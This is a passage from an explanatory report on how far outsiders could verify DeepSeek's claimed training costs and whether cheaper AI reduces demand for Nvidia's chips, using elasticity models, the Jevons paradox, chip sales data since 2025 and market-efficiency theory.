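| Input already stored from an earlier request | $0.14 | $7.50 | 54 |
| Output | $2.19 | $60.00 | 27 |

Epoch AI attributed most of the 27-fold price gap between OpenAI's model and R1 to OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's very thin ones, so the gap does not mean that R1 needed a twenty-seventh of the chips. Epoch AI could not rule out that R1 was also somewhat more efficient. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain customers. They also noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1, with none of the excitement.

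Prices can also change when costs have not. On 9 February 2025 a promotion ended and the price of V3's output rose from 2 yuan per million tokens to 8 (about $0.27 to $1.09), according to TechNode's *DeepSeek-V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025). R1's low price was still some evidence of its computing costs, because the weights were public. Any firm could rent accelerators and offer the model itself, so the cost of renting them limited what anyone could charge, as Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*.

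### What outsiders could test, estimate or only trust

| Claim | Status in January 2025 | What outsiders had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Size and design of V3 and R1 | Testable at once | The published weights |
| Quality of R1 | Testable at once | Benchmarks and users' votes |
| Price of R1 | Testable at once | The API |
| Computing needed for V3's final run | Open to estimate | Model size and reported tokens |
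| Cost of R1's reinforcement learning | Open to estimate | Details in the R1 paper |
| Hours used and tokens trained on | On trust | DeepSeek's word |
| Chips owned | On trust | Rumour and analysts' estimates |
| Total spending | On trust | Analysts' estimates |

Test results supported DeepSeek's claims about R1's performance. In DeepSeek's own comparison, o1 led on six of the eleven measures that had scores for both models, and R1 led on five. R1 scored 79.8 per cent to o1's 79.2 on a mathematics competition for American school students, but 30 per cent to o1's 47 on a test of short factual questions. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because access to o1 is difficult from mainland China. Independent evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two unnamed models. By 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model, after the site corrected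 for style.

Testing also revealed errors in the coverage. On the day of the sell-off, Kahn (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop. The published R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server. DeepSeek released six much smaller models alongside it, trained on R1's answers, and the claim fits only the smallest of those.

The method behind R1 also held up when other researchers tried it. Two days before the sell-off, a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had applied a similar approach to a model about a hundredth of R1's size, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* by Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) of the Alan Turing Institute. Training on only 8,000 practice problems doubled the model's score on the same mathematics competition, from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent.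 This was good evidence that reinforcement learning could be cheap, but it didn't show what DeepSeek had spent.

The reported cost of V3 can be checked by estimating how much computation its training required. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's cluster could have done more than four times that in the reported time, so it ran at about 23 per cent of its theoretical speed. Epoch AI found this unremarkable and thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much. Part of the answer is that a mixture of experts forces chips to spend much of their time exchanging data. Epoch AI saw no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported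 its costs.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result by a different method. Its general formulas for training costs predict about 2.5 million accelerator-hours for a model like V3, against the 2.8 million reported. Later models from other labs are also consistent with DeepSeek's figure. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, which has 120 billion parameters, took 2.1 million hours on H100s, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*.

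These checks rely on the number of training tokens, which, as Amodei pointed out, nobody can determine from the model's weights. He accepted the $6 million figure anyway. A very large lie would have been hard to make consistent. If the final run had cost $100 million, DeepSeek would have had to train on about 265 trillion tokens, eighteen times the reported number, or run its chips at little more than 1 per cent of their speed. It could have hidden failed runs and experiments far more easily, but it never claimed that the $5.576 million included them.

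Doubts on the day were mostly about chips. Kahn reported that many AI researchers disbelieved DeepSeek's account, and that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said he had information that DeepSeek had secretly obtained 50,000 H100s, chips that American export rules kept out of China. Patel and colleagues also arrived at a total of 50,000, but said it was a mixture of three kinds of chip, two of which Nvidia had at some point been allowed to sell in China. In interviews, Amodei had repeated the claim that they were all H100s, but he corrected himself in his essay. He still described the total as "reported" and said he could not be sure of it.

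There was also doubt about where DeepSeek's training data came from. On 29 January OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models, meaning trained on their answers. Patel and colleagues also believed that some of the data came from OpenAI, but Mercer and colleagues, writing a few days later, had seen no confirmation. If it was true, the reported hours and dollars would not change, but they would be a weaker guide to the cost of building a model without a stronger one to learn from.

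### Comparison with American models

The figures that made $5.576 million look astonishingly low came largely from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University. Taboga gives the Index's estimates of the computing cost of training as about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By these estimates, the three models cost between 14 and 34 times as much to train as V3. Both the Index's estimates and DeepSeek's figure leave out research and staff, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

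The comparison is less fair on rental prices. The AI Index used cloud rental prices, according to Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*, and these were well above DeepSeek's $2 an hour. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million accelerator-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3, according to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy quoted in Willison's *DeepSeek v3*. Dividing Llama's $170 million by its hours gives about $5.50 an hour. At $2 an hour, Llama would have cost $62 million, which is 11 times as much as V3 instead of 30 times.

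The choice of method affects the cost estimate for any model. In a separate study of up to 45 frontier models, Epoch AI estimated training costs in three ways: from hardware wear and energy use, from cloud rental prices, and from a fuller count that included research staff and experiments. On the fuller count, hardware made up only 47 to 67 per cent of development costs for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

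GPT-4 also came out 21 months before V3, when chips were more expensive and methods less advanced, so some of the difference in cost is due to V3's later release. How much depends on how fast costs were already falling.

### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

Amodei argued in his essay that V3 lay roughly on an existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. In 2020 his team had published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone. He compared V3 with American models that were most of a year older, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, so by his estimate a new model of equal quality should have been three or four times cheaper to train. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models, by an amount worth another factor of two in cost, so he considered a model about eight times cheaper to be normal.

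Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train but declined to give an exact figure. The trend implied an eightfold reduction in cost, and eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was no better than the trend. Amodei thought it was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

He had reasons to play DeepSeek down, since he ran a competitor and was using the essay to argue for tighter limits on chip exports to China. The factor of two for quality is his own judgement, and only Anthropic could check the cost of Sonnet. But Epoch AI, which had no such stake, reached a similar view, that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency.

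The result changes if V3 is compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of about 1.8 in five months. V3 took 11 times fewer GPU-hours and, in Karpathy's view, looked like the stronger model, so DeepSeek was far ahead of the trend by this comparison. The public knew Meta's cost because Meta published its GPU-hours, while Anthropic and OpenAI kept theirs private. Some of what looked like a Chinese breakthrough was probably efficiency that the best American labs had already reached without the public knowing.

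Later work puts the trend higher than Amodei did. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Hardware is also getting cheaper, and Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) estimated that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls 30 per cent a year. Together, the two trends would make a given model eight to nine times cheaper to train each year. If algorithmic efficiency was already improving sixfold a year in 2024, a year's progress combined with Amodei's factor of two would have made it normal to train a model for a twelfth of what Sonnet cost. V3 would then have beaten the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than $67 million.

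Investors learned little from V3 about the cost of AI if their forecasts of Nvidia's sales already assumed that it would fall that fast, as Colello said Morningstar's broadly did. Those who thought a strong model typically needed the 30.8 million GPU hours Meta used had much more to revise.

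## Whether cheaper AI means fewer chips sold

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares because of DeepSeek were forecasting lower chip sales. Eric Diton, president of the investment firm Wealth Alliance, recalled their reasoning a year later in a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal: if labs could build AI far more cheaply, "Nvidia's not going to be able to sell these expensive chips". That conclusion depends on three claims:

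1. Labs can produce the same AI with fewer chips.
2. Other labs will copy the method.
3. People will not use enough extra AI to make up for the saving.

### The saving and how it spreads

Labs had already been finding ways to produce the same AI with fewer chips for years. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) quotes a 2024 estimate that the cost of inference, for a model of constant quality, was falling about tenfold a year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, based on prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Nvidia's revenue was growing by 94 per cent a year just before the sell-off, so large savings had not stopped its customers from ordering more accelerators.

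Other companies were also likely to copy DeepSeek's methods, because DeepSeek had described them, and companies that only wanted R1's low running costs could run R1 itself. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for customers on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, most of them serving open-weight models. If Amodei was right that the best American labs were already about as efficient as DeepSeek, those labs had less to copy, and their chip orders already reflected the saving.

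The sellers' case therefore depended mostly on how much more AI people would use once it became cheaper.

### The condition for chip demand to fall

For AI, the price elasticity of demand (ε) is the percentage rise in use when the price falls by 1 per cent. If ε is 0.5, a 1 per cent price cut raises use by about 0.5 per cent.

Suppose one accelerator-hour produces *a* tokens and people buy Q tokens a year at a price of p each. The accelerator-hours they need are H = Q/a. If the elasticity is the same at every price, demand is

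Q = k × p^(−ε)

where k covers everything except price that affects demand, such as how useful the models are. Now a new method multiplies the tokens from each accelerator-hour by e. If the rent of an accelerator does not change and AI companies pass on the whole saving, the price of a token falls to p/e. Then

new Q = k × (p/e)^(−ε) = e^ε × old Q

new H = (e^ε × old Q)/(e × a) = e^(ε−1) × old H

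Use rises by a factor of e^ε, but each token needs only 1/e as much accelerator time, so the number of accelerator-hours changes by e^(ε−1). It falls if ε is below 1, stays the same if ε is exactly 1, and rises if ε is above 1. For a tenfold gain in efficiency:

| Elasticity | AI use | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.1 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
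| 1.3 | 20 times | 2.0 times |

Total spending on AI changes by the same factor as accelerator-hours, because the rent per hour is constant. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) proves the general result that total spending rises as the price falls whenever ε is above 1. The paper predicts that demand for AI will meet that condition but does not measure it.

An elasticity of 0.5 would have been worse for Nvidia than the table suggests, because a cloud company with 100,000 accelerators would need only 32,000 after the tenfold gain. It would have no reason to order more until demand had tripled from other causes, which would take about 20 months if demand at a constant price doubled every year.

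Efficiency also improves continuously. With the fourfold yearly gain that Amodei assumed and an elasticity of 0.5, the number of chips needed would halve each year if nothing else changed. Demand at a constant price would have to double every year to keep the number of chips steady. Chip sales can therefore grow quickly even when ε is below 1, if k grows quickly enough.

### Jevons and coal

The case where ε is above 1 is called the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he worried that Britain would exhaust its cheap coal. Some of his contemporaries expected better steam engines and furnaces to solve the problem by burning less, but Jevons replied that "the very contrary is the truth". *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, summarises his argument that more efficient engines made coal-powered energy cheaper and so more widely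 used.

Jevons's best-known example was Scottish iron. Ironmakers had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron to less than a third, yet total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, which implies that iron output rose about thirtyfold. If cheaper fuel had caused all of that growth, the elasticity of demand would have been about 3.1. But Britain was also building railways and iron ships then, which would have raised demand for iron at any price. Jevons showed that efficiency and coal use had risen together and offered a plausible mechanism, but his figures do not separate the effect of price from the growth of the economy.

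Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, applied the idea to DeepSeek a few hours before American markets opened on 27 January 2025. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote on social media, predicting that AI use would soar as it became more efficient and accessible. Pat Gelsinger, who had left as Intel's chief executive the month before, also argued that far cheaper computing would expand the market and said investors were getting it wrong. Nadella had an interest in the argument because Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres and needed shareholders to believe that customers would use them. Neither man gave an estimate of ε.

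### Nvidia's and Huang's replies

In its statement that day, Nvidia called R1 an example of test-time scaling and also mentioned three "scaling laws", regularities by which more computing produces better results. The company said that pre-training and post-training continued to scale, and that test-time scaling was new (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). Post-training is everything a lab does to a model after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning behind R1.

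Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave his own reply in a February 2025 interview for DDN, a data-storage company that works with Nvidia. He said investors had imagined that "the world was pretraining and then inference", and had concluded from a cheap training run that AI no longer needed much computing. In his view, they had overlooked post-training, the stage where labs teach models to reason, which still took a huge amount of computing.

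Nadella claimed that people would use more AI because it was cheaper, which is a claim about ε, whereas Nvidia and Huang claimed that the newest kind of AI needs more computing per task, which raises k. If a reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens per answer, it cancels a tenfold gain in efficiency even if nobody asks more questions.

R1 only partly supported Huang's claim about post-training. It wrote long answers, but its reinforcement learning cost $294,000, about 5 per cent of the cost of V3's final run. In early 2025, the claim was therefore a forecast that later models would need far more post-training than R1 had.

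### Estimates of the elasticity

Economists began to publish estimates only after the sell-off, mostly from OpenRouter data. They disagree widely, partly because they measure different things.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) compared the price and use of many models on OpenRouter's marketplace. It was a joint study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Models that were 10 per cent cheaper had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. At that elasticity, a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the need for chips by almost 90 per cent. But expensive models are usually better and heavily used for that reason, so a comparison across models hides much of the effect of price. The study also found some signs of the Jevons paradox among cheap, fast models, which developers had built into many products,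 though it did not test for cause and effect.

Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing different companies that offered the same open-weight model. They also found a low elasticity, 0.55, when they ignored differences between models. It rose to 1.08 when they compared prices for the same model, and to 1.11 in their strictest test, which also allowed for lasting differences between sellers. If 1.11 held for the whole market, a tenfold efficiency gain would raise chip demand by 29 per cent.

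The figure cannot apply to the whole market, however. A developer who switches to a cheaper seller of R1 shifts sales from one company to another without using more AI overall. Some of this switching may not be the developer's decision, because OpenRouter can automatically send requests to cheaper sellers. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the market-wide elasticity was substantially smaller than 1.11, which counts against the Jevons paradox in the short run.

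Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7 for a typical model. They noted that this is hard to reconcile with how companies set prices. A seller that loses only 0.7 per cent of its sales by charging 1 per cent more should keep raising its price until customers become more sensitive to it. Unmeasured differences in quality probably lowered their estimate, as they do in any comparison between models.

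None of these figures measures what investors needed to know in January 2025, which was how the whole market would respond over several years. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes between how buyers react to a temporary price change and how they react when prices keep falling and capacity keeps growing. Firms need time to find uses for AI and rebuild their work around it, and Demirer and colleagues left open the possibility that the long-run elasticity is above 1.

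### Slow adoption, unshared savings and better models

The result e^(ε−1) rests on assumptions that are not quite true of the AI industry. The first is that demand responds at once. Zhang and colleagues found that developers on OpenRouter took about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment to a change in the models on offer, although switching there means changing one line of code. Entirely new uses take longer. If ε were 0.5 in the first year but 1.3 in the long run, a tenfold gain would first cut the need for accelerators to a third and later raise it to double its original level. Because most of a share's value comes from later years, such a temporary fall in Nvidia's orders would justify only a small fall in its share price.

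AI companies may also keep part of the saving as profit. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold but companies only halve their prices. With an elasticity of 1.3, use rises by a factor of 2^1.3, or about 2.5, while each token needs a tenth of the accelerator time. Companies then need 75 per cent fewer accelerators, even though demand is elastic. The Jevons paradox therefore requires enough competition to push prices down, as well as customers who respond to lower prices.

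Zhang and colleagues found that posted prices on OpenRouter for models that had been more expensive than V3 barely changed in the eight weeks after R1's release. Over a longer period, Demirer and colleagues found that sellers of closed models, whose weights are private, changed their prices in 1.8 per cent of weeks, compared with 5.5 per cent for open-weight models. Closed labs tend to release a better model at about the old price instead of cutting the price of the old one.

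If a lab keeps its training budget the same after an efficiency gain, it rents as many accelerator-hours as before and gets a better model. Its demand for chips does not change, just as if the price elasticity of demand (ε) were 1. Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay that efficiency gains usually lead labs to spend more on training, because a more intelligent model is worth so much to them.

Buyers have taken most of the benefit of falling AI prices as better AI and relatively little of it as cheaper AI. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, while the quality of the typical model in use rose by almost half on their index. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the price of AI of a given quality fell by 71 per cent a year between early 2024 and October 2026, but the average price paid fell by only 17 per cent a year.

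According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Meta, which buys chips, told investors in October 2026 that it expected to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That is the same gain as in the worked example. Meta still raised the lower end of its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure from $130 billion to $135 billion.

### Pressure on Nvidia's margins

Nvidia could also earn less without selling fewer chips. The derivation holds the rent of an accelerator constant, but customers with cheaper methods can bargain harder, and some can switch to suppliers such as AMD or to Google's own chips.

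Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is 75 per cent, close to Nvidia's actual figure. If the price falls by 20 per cent to $80, Nvidia's gross profit per chip falls from $75 to $55, and it has to sell 36 per cent more chips to earn the same gross profit.

Nvidia's margins have held up so far. It reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from 73.4 per cent a year earlier. It forecast 71 to 72 per cent for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Its gross profit would rise even at that lower margin, because it expected revenue to grow to about $130 billion.

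### Token use, chip sales and capital expenditure since January 2025

The fall in chip sales that investors feared when they sold their shares has not happened. The table compares figures from early 2025 with the latest ones. The four cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and, for simplicity, Meta.

| | Around the sell-off | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly tokens on OpenRouter | 0.53 trillion (January 2025) | 164 trillion (October 2026) | about 310 times |
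| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | $39.3 billion (to January 2025) | $115.8 billion (to October 2026) | 2.9 times |
| Yearly capital expenditure of the four cloud companies | about $250 billion (2024) | $720–740 billion (2026 forecast) | 2.9 times |

The OpenRouter figures come from Taboga for January 2025 and from Zhang and colleagues for October 2026. Taboga also gives weekly totals of 7.49 trillion tokens in January 2026 and 58 trillion in July 2026, so use nearly tripled again between July and October. OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers are developers who want to switch models easily, and it does not handle the labs' own consumer products or large companies with negotiated contracts. Other customers have increased their use more slowly. Peterson (2026) reports in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that firms with OpenAI's enterprise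 product in June 2025 received about four times as many tokens from it by March 2026.

Nvidia's revenue rose steadily over the same period, from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025, $82 billion in the quarter to April 2026 and $96.2 billion in the quarter after that. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the latest figure was 103 per cent higher than a year earlier.

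Capital expenditure grew just as fast. The four cloud companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, put their 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level. Analysts were still underestimating this spending a year after DeepSeek. In January 2026 the forecasts Bloomberg collected averaged about $475 billion, two-thirds of what the companies now plan to spend. Amazon and Google have told investors to expect a further increase in 2027.

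### Why the growth does not measure the elasticity

Taboga calls the growth since January 2025 the "Jevons paradox in practice", while *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) says only that falling prices and rising use are consistent with such a rebound. Cheaper AI surely contributed to the growth, since bulk document processing and continuous code generation (both examples from *Photons = Tokens*) use so many tokens that few customers could have afforded them at earlier prices.

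But the models also became more capable, which raises k, and in the formula a higher k increases chip demand whatever the value of ε. A company that would not have used the models of early 2025 to write its software at any price may pay a great deal for a model that does it well. Programming now accounts for half of the use that OpenRouter has classified by purpose. Models also do more work per request, especially as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves and may call a model hundreds of times before they finish.

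Use of OpenRouter rose about 310-fold in 21 months. If the average price paid fell by 17 per cent a year, it would have fallen by 28 per cent over that time. Attributing all the growth to the lower price would then give an elasticity of about 18, which is absurd. At the 71 per cent a year that Zhang and colleagues estimated for a given quality, the price would have fallen by 89 per cent, which gives an elasticity of about 2.6. This looks more reasonable, but it still includes the effects of better models, new habits and new customers joining OpenRouter. Like Jevons's figures for Scottish iron, it doesn't measure the response to price.

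Measuring the long-run elasticity properly would require knowing how many chips Nvidia would have sold if AI had improved as much but had not become cheaper, which nobody can observe. Chip sales have risen since January 2025, which rules out the sellers' conclusion for this period but does not establish that efficiency caused the rise. The elasticity might still have been below 1, in which case Nvidia would have sold even more chips without DeepSeek's methods.

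### Optical fibre around 2000

The market for optical fibre shows how suppliers can lose even when use keeps growing fast. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid enormous lengths of fibre, the glass strands that carry internet traffic as light. Many relied on the claim that traffic was doubling every hundred days. Executives at WorldCom, which ran a large part of the internet's long-distance network, promoted the claim, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in a 1998 report.

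The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, and his colleague Kerry Coffman checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. They estimated in 1998 that it was only doubling about once a year, apart from a burst of much faster growth in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko's later work found that traffic had continued to roughly double each year. Over three years, doubling every hundred days would multiply traffic by about 2,000, compared with 8 for doubling every year.

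Meanwhile, engineers found ways to send dozens of signals down one strand at once, each in a different colour of light. Companies could then raise the capacity of fibre already in the ground by replacing only the equipment at each end. If traffic grows eightfold while each strand's capacity grows sixteenfold, half of the existing strands are enough, and nobody needs new ones for the time being. By common estimates, less than a tenth of the fibre in America's long-distance networks was in use in 2002, the year WorldCom went bankrupt. The yearly revenue of Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from about $7.1 billion in 2000 to about $3.2 billion in 2002, and its shares lost about 99 per cent of their value.

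Jevons's supporters could argue that they were right about the fibre market in the long run, since internet traffic kept growing for decades. But that growth did little for investors who had bought Corning's shares in 2000.

An efficiency announcement can affect accelerators in the same way, because a better method makes every accelerator a cloud company already owns more productive. Buyers have also made commitments far in advance. Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September 2026. Peterson cites a report that Anthropic owed at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade, some 80 per cent of it payable whether or not the company used the capacity. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If demand grows more slowly than these companies expect, they will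 have to pay for computing they cannot sell.

AI labs are short of capacity today, while most of the fibre was idle. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it could not serve them all. Accelerators also age faster than fibre, which lasts for decades, so a surplus of them would probably not hold back new orders for as long. Google, for instance, writes off its servers over six years.

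The cloud companies may run out of money to buy more chips before demand runs out. Over the year to September 2026, the four together had $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion the year before. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in. For chip sales to keep growing at the recent pace, the cloud companies would have to borrow more or earn much more from AI.

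## When it makes sense to sell on an unverified claim

Selling Nvidia's shares on 27 January 2025 could be rational even though no seller could prove that DeepSeek's methods would reduce chip sales, or even that V3 had cost what DeepSeek said. A share price depends on how likely investors think each outcome is, and they can revise those estimates long before anyone knows the outcome.

### Market efficiency

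Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) defines an efficient market as one in which prices at any time "fully reflect" all available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that competition produces this result. If something suggests that a share will be worth more than its price, traders buy it until the price has risen enough to remove the profit. When the news is bad, they sell in the same way.

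The available information includes unverified claims, weighted by how likely they are to be true. Suppose a share will be worth $50 if a claim is true and $100 if it is false, and the evidence supports a 34 per cent chance that it is true. The share is worth 0.34 × $50 + 0.66 × $100, or $83, on average. If it still traded at $100 while investors waited for proof, selling it would be profitable on average, and the selling would push the price down to about $83 before anyone knew whether the claim was true. Once they knew, the price would move to $50 or $100. A rise to $100 would not mean that $83 had been a mistake, because that price already allowed for a 66 per cent chance that the claim was false.

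In a sequel, *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (1991), Fama acknowledged that gathering information and trading on it cost money. He thought it more sensible to say that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it is no longer profitable. He also stressed that nobody can test efficiency on its own, because calling a price wrong requires a model of the right price, and the model may be wrong instead. This is a serious obstacle to judging the sell-off, since Morningstar's and Damodaran's estimates of Nvidia's value were $52 apart.

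### The probability behind a 17 per cent fall

DeepSeek's claim threatened Nvidia's value only if it was true, other labs copied the method, and demand for AI did not make up for the saving. Call this combination the bad scenario. Let p be its probability and L the fraction of Nvidia's value that it would destroy. If the shares would be worth V without it, they are worth V × (1 − pL) today. When news raises the probability from p₀ to p₁, the price falls by

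fall = (p₁ − p₀) × L/(1 − p₀ × L)

Suppose investors had given the bad scenario no chance on the Friday. If that scenario would halve Nvidia's value, a 17 per cent fall means that they now put its probability at 34 per cent (0.17/0.5). If it would cut the value by 30 per cent, they put it at about 57 per cent. In the earlier worked example, the company's value halves if its growth over five years drops from 30 per cent a year to about 11.5 per cent, and falls by 30 per cent if growth drops to about 20 per cent.

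Bayes' rule can help judge whether the evidence justified such a change. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. New evidence should multiply those odds by the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not coming. The last two columns of the table assume that investors had already given the bad scenario a 10 per cent chance.

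| Loss in the bad scenario | Rise in probability, from zero | Probability after the fall, from 10% | Times likelier the evidence must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 points | 42% | 6.6 |
| 30% | 57 points | 65% | 17 |
| 20% | 85 points | 93% | 125 |

By that weekend, there was good evidence that R1 was a strong model and that labs could train such models cheaply. There was much less evidence about demand. A cheap Chinese model could just as well have appeared whether or not cheaper AI sells more chips, so its release was little evidence either way. Suppose investors were 90 per cent sure that the claim was true and 90 per cent sure that others would copy the method. For the chance of both happening and demand badly disappointing to reach 34 per cent, they still needed to put the chance of such weak demand at 42 per cent. For the combined chance to reach 57 per cent, they needed to put it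 at 70 per cent.

A rise of 57 points was therefore unreasonable on the evidence. A rise of 34 points is also hard to defend, though less so for someone who had believed that a leading model needed ten times as much computing as V3. Investors may have considered several scenarios. Adding 16 points to the chance of losing half and 45 points to the chance of losing a fifth also produces a 17 per cent fall. This is easier to believe, but 45 points is still a large change for one weekend.

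### Selling first and checking later

One reason to sell at once is that verification can take a long time. Nature published R1's training cost almost eight months after the sell-off, and outsiders still have only DeepSeek's word for the hours spent training V3. Some of the relevant information was also private. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House of Representatives' China committee, wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support, citing Nvidia records that credited "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for its H800 chips (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says*, 2026). Investors who had known this a year earlier would have had more reason to believe DeepSeek.

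Other people trade while the claim is still unverified. In the example, an investor who holds the share at $100 until the price adjusts loses $17. An investor who sells at $100 can buy the share back if the claim proves false, losing little more than the cost of trading.

On the Monday, investors had little time to sell on the claim. Barchart's *DeepSeek Doomsday for Nvidia Stock?* reported that Nvidia was down more than 11 per cent in morning trading, at about $127. Someone who sold then received about $8 a share more than someone who sold at the close, but about $2 less than someone who sold at Tuesday's close of $128.86.

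It is rational to abandon an investment whose assumptions new information could disprove, as Confino (2025) argued in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, but only while the price is still too high. The share in the example is worth $83 to someone who thinks the bad scenario is 34 per cent likely. Someone who thinks it 20 per cent likely values the share at $90, and so should sell at $100 but buy at $83. By Monday's close, a holder who expected the bad scenario to halve Nvidia's value had reason to sell only if they thought it more than 34 per cent likely.

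Selling on every alarming story is also expensive, because much of the news about a company has no bearing on its value. Trading a share as popular as Nvidia's costs very little, but the tax on a gain can be large. An American who had bought at the start of 2023 for about $15 and sold on Monday morning for $127 would have owed about $22 a share at the top long-term rate of 20 per cent. The share price fell $24 that day. The investor would owe tax on a later sale too, so the cost of selling on Monday is having to pay the tax earlier.

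The buyer may also know more than the seller. Funds whose analysts had studied DeepSeek's V3 report in December could have been buying on the Monday. Potential buyers worried that sellers knew more. On the Tuesday, the trader Ponsi (2025), in *I'm Not Buying the Nvidia, AI Dip as Questions About DeepSeek Persist*, refused to "provide liquidity for someone's exit plan". He compared DeepSeek to a new smartphone that matched every rival at a tenth of the price and so would hurt phone makers and their suppliers. The comparison is weaker for Nvidia, which supplied DeepSeek as well as its rivals.

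### Why someone has to be paid to check

If prices already reflected everything, nobody would earn anything by checking DeepSeek's figures. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, built a model of this problem. A share's return is

u = θ + ε

Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. For Nvidia, θ could be the part of DeepSeek's effect on chip orders that an expert could work out, and c the expert's fee. Traders who do not pay see only the share price. The price may be low because informed traders have found bad news or because other people are selling for unrelated reasons, and the uninformed cannot tell which.

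Suppose the price revealed θ perfectly. Traders who had paid c could have read the same information from the price for nothing, so they would stop paying. The price would then contain no information about θ, and checking would become profitable again. The market can settle only where the price reveals part of θ and the gains from checking just cover its cost. Grossman and Stiglitz's equations give the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals:

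ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here a is the traders' aversion to risk, c is the cost of checking, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If checking is free, ρ² is 1. If a × c is 0.1 and n is 1, ρ² is about 0.78, so the price reveals about 78 per cent of the variance of θ.

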